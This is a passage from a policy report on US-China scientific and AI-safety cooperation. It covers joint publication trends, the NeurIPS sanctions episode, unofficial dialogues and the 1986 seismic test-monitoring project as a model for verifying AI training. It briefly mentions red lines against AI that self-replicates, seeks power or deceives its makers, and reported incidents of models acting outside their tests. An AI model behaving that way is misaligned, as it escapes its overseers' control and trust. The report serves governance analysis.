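Cooperation between engineers proved more fragile, and its survival depended mainly on the law. RISC-V members could keep working together because no rule forbade it, while employees of sanctioned Russian companies lost their positions in Linux regardless of what their colleagues thought of them. A joint AI project would face the same legal constraints. Good relations between its engineers might help it recover from a dispute but would not exempt it from sanctions.

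None of the cases shows governments trusting each other more. Iranian programmers had full access to GitHub when American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. No one would expect a website for programmers to prevent that, and relations might have been worse without such contacts. But American lawmakers grew more suspicious of RISC-V as it succeeded, which suggests that shared projects do not have a strong effect on governments.

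The cases also make cooperation look more successful than it is, because projects that never began leave no record. A Chinese company that feared sanctions may have kept its code at home, and an American company's lawyers may have advised against a joint project. Even in the successful projects, members shared what they had least to lose by sharing. RISC-V's members publish a common standard but keep their best chip designs to themselves, so its survival is poor evidence that American and Chinese laboratories could jointly develop a frontier model.

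Researchers could get a fairer picture by tracking every project that had both American and Chinese contributors in, say, early 2019, including those that were abandoned after Huawei's blacklisting that May. They could compare these with similar projects whose contributors came from only one of the two countries. That would show how often cooperation survives once begun. To learn how often fear prevents it, they would have to ask engineers and company lawyers about the projects they decided against.

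## What joint research between rivals has achieved

American and Chinese scientists have also worked together on AI research, and for years each country was the other's largest partner in the field. It is much harder to find out whether joint research changed either government's actions than to count the joint papers. Most of the evidence on this question comes from a few projects on AI safety and an older one on nuclear tests.

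### How often they publish together

Analysts usually call a paper joint if its authors list at least one American and one Chinese institution. By that measure, joint AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021. They see a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Marina Zhang describes two clusters of researchers, one around China and one around the United States, and says their joint AI work peaked in 2019.

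The exact year of the peak is uncertain. Feng's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* reported that Stanford had counted about 9,660 joint AI papers in 2021, down from more than 10,000 the year before. But the 2023 edition of Stanford's report shows a rise of 2.1% for 2021, and ETO, a research project at Georgetown University, found one of about 3%. Databases add some papers late, and analysts disagree about which papers count as AI, so a small change in the latest year may disappear in a recount. All three counts suggest that rapid growth had ended by 2021.

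ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from an Australian think tank, covers 74 technologies, of which AI is only a part. In 2016 American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations, but the share has since fallen to slightly more than a quarter. The United States is still China's largest research partner. ASPI also calculates the intensity of collaboration, which is joint output *C* divided by the geometric average of the two countries' total outputs:

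*I* = *C* / √(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

Intensity can fall even if researchers write as many joint papers as before. Suppose each country publishes 100,000 papers a year and 10,000 are joint, an intensity of 10%. If China's output rises to 400,000 and nothing else changes, intensity drops to 5%. Some of the decline ASPI reports therefore reflects the growth of Chinese science, which gives Chinese researchers more partners at home.

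### Whether policy caused the decline

Across all fields, joint U.S.–China papers fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. Meanwhile, American scientists published more with some other foreign partners. Between 2017 and 2024, their papers with co-authors in the European Union rose by 21%, and those with Indian co-authors nearly doubled.

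The decline began around the time the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative in 2018. The programme was meant to stop economic espionage, but it mainly prosecuted academics for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. The department ended it in 2022.

The Quincy Institute also points out that joint work shrank in sensitive subjects, with joint papers on "advanced neural network applications" falling by 54% over a decade. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because joint papers on a method of water treatment, which few officials would consider a military risk, fell by 46%. Topics also go out of fashion, and researchers who once wrote about neural networks may now publish under a different label.

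Economists have tried to isolate the effect of policy by comparing similar groups of people. Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang (2024), cited in Nature's *China–US research collaborations are in decline* (2024), studied life scientists in the United States before and after the National Institutes of Health began investigating undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those with partners in other foreign countries, especially on measures that included citations. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019.

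These comparisons make it more likely that American policy and political tension caused some of the damage. But neither study measured joint AI papers, so the size of the effect in AI is unknown.

Funding limits are easier to trace to a decision. ASPI reports that Britain's national research funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022.

Fear can also end a collaboration that no rule forbids. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. According to the Quincy Institute, some Chinese research groups now avoid American partners because those partnerships could harm their careers.

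### The NeurIPS sanctions rule

In 2026, a rule at NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, quickly damaged relations among scientists. The conference announced in its handbook, published on 23 March, that it could not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions, and linked to a broad government database. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) names Huawei, the drone maker DJI and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies affected. The year before, researchers in China had presented more papers at NeurIPS than researchers in the United States.

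The organisers withdrew the rule four days later. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, explained that the database covered many more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers.

The apology did not end the dispute. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential state-backed body, had already cut funding for scientists who wanted to attend. It then confirmed that it would not count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when assessing researchers. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared Chinese institutions would consider it "politically incorrect".

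The engineering association IEEE had made a similar reversal in 2019, when it barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers and lifted the ban within days. American organisations seem to have adopted both rules out of legal caution. Chinese scientists still learned that they could lose access at short notice, and the Chinese association's response then discouraged them from returning. NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026.

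### Why joint papers do not measure trust

A joint paper shows that researchers had contact and produced something, but it does not show how closely they worked or what their governments thought of each other. Some counts treat a paper as joint even if its only author is a Chinese scientist at Stanford who also lists a university in Beijing.

The number of joint AI papers kept growing in the late 2010s, while the US and Chinese governments grew more suspicious of each other. The United States launched the China Initiative in 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in 2019, around the time joint work peaked. From 2024, according to the Quincy Institute, a House committee treated co-authorship with Chinese scientists as a security threat in itself, so more contact gave some officials another reason for distrust.

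*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* finds that joint US-Chinese AI papers have more influence on later research. Collaboration may not be the reason, because strong researchers probably find foreign partners more easily. Even if collaboration does improve the papers, that could make each government more worried about what the other gains.

### Joint work on AI safety

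Cooperation on AI safety involves far fewer people than ordinary AI research, and it expanded while joint papers declined. Yaqi Li, a recent graduate, argues in the China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) that private funding protected this cooperation from changes of government.

| Project | Who took part | Were both countries present? | What they produced | Known link to an official decision |
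|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, five meetings since 2023 | Leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China | Yes | Joint statements, including five "red lines" in 2024 | None |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | 88 signatories from 11 countries | Yes | A list of research priorities | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | About 100 experts, with advisers chosen by some 30 governments | Yes in 2025; the United States did not back the 2026 edition | A review of the evidence on AI risks | Governments commissioned it and received it before their summits |
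| Joint tests by government AI institutes, since 2024 | Members of an international network, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore | The United States only | Test results and shared methods | The institutes are official bodies, but no US-China decision followed |
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, 12 rounds since 2019 | Nearly 40 experts | Yes | A glossary and shared principles on military AI | Possibly the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons |

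The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants at the 2024 meeting in Beijing agreed on red lines under which nobody should build AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers. DeepSeek's 2026 release policy also uses red lines, but its wording comes from a framework by two Chinese organisations. Chinese officials have long used the phrase "red lines" for many kinds of limit, so its use in the policy does not prove that the meeting influenced DeepSeek.

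The International AI Safety Report had the clearest route to governments. They commissioned it at a summit in Britain in November 2023, where both the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio led the writing, and the first edition appeared in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris. Both governments had the same review of the evidence, but China signed the Paris declaration and the United States refused.

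Joint testing comes closest to the sharing of evaluations that some specialists recommend, but China is not involved. In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models to see why different laboratories got different results. No Chinese institute took part when British and American testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in 2026.

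Several research organisations formed a Chinese counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, in February 2025. Some of its members have direct ties to the government. China Focus argues that this gives them more influence in Beijing but makes foreign colleagues wonder whether they are hearing independent opinions. American participants speak more freely but seldom advise the people who write American AI policy.

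### Unofficial talks and the nuclear promise

The joint work most likely to have influenced policy is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Tsinghua centre where Xiao Qian works. The two institutions published a glossary in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. China Daily quotes Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, as saying that writing it helped each side understand why the other defined a term differently.

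In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the participants had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi made a similar promise seven months later. It was the first time China had taken this position publicly, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). A speaker at a Brookings (2025) event said the organisers were proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle from their talks.

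The order of events is consistent with the dialogue having had an influence, but there are other explanations. The United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 nuclear strategy, so its position did not depend on the dialogue. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. The American and Chinese governments also held official talks in Geneva that month, and *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits those talks with a later agreement.

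The dialogue probably mattered more on the Chinese side, if it mattered at all. Tsinghua's experts could have told officials in Beijing what the Americans meant by the promise and that China would lose little by making it. Historians would need to see the advice Chinese officials received, or a credible account from someone who drafted the statement, to confirm this. The organisers know what happened in their own meetings, but they have an obvious interest in concluding that the dialogue mattered.

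DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes separate talks in May 2024 between experts with close government ties. ChinaTalk cites a count of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. An idea that came up in several of these meetings is hard to credit to any one of them.

The origins of the incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 are even harder to trace. The channel resembles what Godek and Elmgren had just proposed. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) also reports that Chinese officials discussed AI with American visitors at a semi-official dialogue in Beijing in August. But the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot had acted outside their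 tests that summer. Those incidents might have persuaded both governments to create a channel even without advice from scholars.

Trust does not seem to be what kept the unofficial talks going. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes their survival to mutual interest instead.

### Seismic stations at nuclear test sites

Scientists had more visible success in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Reagan administration argued that the Soviet Union had probably broken this limit and could hide smaller explosions under a complete ban.

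On 28 May 1986, while Gorbachev's suspension of Soviet nuclear tests was in effect, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed that each side would have three seismic stations around the other's main test site. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the project was meant to show that verification need not prevent a ban, and to improve estimates of the power of test explosions.

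American scientists installed their first monitoring station near Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, in July 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) described it as the first Western one at a Soviet nuclear test site. Soviet scientists planned to set up their own equipment in Nevada later that year, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*.

The instruments recorded movements of the ground. Seismologists turn the magnitude *m* of an explosion into an estimate of its power *Y*, in kilotons, with a formula of the form

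*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*.

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the rock. The old, cold rock around Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves better than the warmer rock under Nevada, so the same bomb produces a larger signal. With commonly used values (*a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for Nevada, *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk), a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet test would estimate about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had cheated.

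American analysts knew they had to correct for the rock at the Soviet site, but they disagreed about how much. Instruments near the site provided direct evidence of how well seismic waves travelled there. In September 1987 the scientists also set off three chemical explosions, each of 10 to 20 tonnes, to see what the stations could detect. The treaty's limit was about 7,500 times the size of the largest explosion.

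The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987 and had the project's stations switched off during its tests. The project was also not fully independent of the Soviet state, because the Communist Party's leadership approved it and planned publicity for it, including an interview in Pravda. Still, letting foreigners install instruments in such a secret area was more convincing than another promise would have been.

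Official talks on testing began in November 1987. The following year each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty. Van der Vink and Paine write that the negotiations changed American attitudes towards Soviet compliance.

Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in a Russian history of the project, credit the scientists with getting stalled talks moving and showing that the accusations of cheating were mistaken. The project probably helped, because it answered a technical objection that officials had raised against a test ban. But Gorbachev wanted an agreement, many members of Congress wanted to limit testing, and relations were improving for other reasons.

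The scientific results did not settle the political argument over a nuclear test ban. Van der Vink and Paine accuse the ban's opponents of misrepresenting ordinary measurement uncertainty as a fatal flaw. The United States continued testing until 1992. It signed a complete ban in 1996 but has never ratified it.

### Why AI is harder to monitor

A nuclear explosion sends waves through the ground even if the people responsible want to keep it secret. NSF (1996), the American government's science funding agency, reported that one network of stations in Central Asia could monitor about 10 million square kilometres for explosions, roughly the area of Canada. AI training produces no comparable signal. A large data centre's electricity use may suggest how much computing power it has, but a better training method might leave no outside sign.

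The seismic measurements also stayed useful because the rock under Kazakhstan did not change between tests. But researchers who measure an AI model may have to start again when its developer releases a new one a few months later.

The scientists of 1986 could also address a specific dispute about a treaty with a numerical limit, whereas the United States and China have no such limit for AI. At a Brookings event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable model for now, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

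The nearest equivalent in AI would be a joint experiment on verification. American and Chinese scientists could install agreed meters at one data centre in each country, train models of known size and check whether the readings showed how much computing power each model's training used. This would test the method before either government had to rely on it. The method would still miss training at sites without meters, whereas distant seismic stations can detect undeclared explosions.

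### What would have happened anyway

Publication counts cover thousands of researchers, but they show only that joint work and political relations changed at about the same time. The pandemic and the growth of Chinese science also happened in that period. A case history can trace an idea from a meeting to a government decision, and the records of the seismic project partly allow this. But people tend to write histories of projects that seem to have succeeded, and participants in unofficial dialogues tend to choose subjects on which agreement already looks possible.

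Neither kind of evidence shows what the governments would have done without the cooperation. Relations between Washington and Beijing might have deteriorated faster if their scientists had never worked together. Biden and Xi might have made their nuclear promise, which required little of either country, without the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Gorbachev and members of Congress would have wanted limits on testing even if the NRDC had never gone to Kazakhstan, so official measurements might still have followed, perhaps a few years later.
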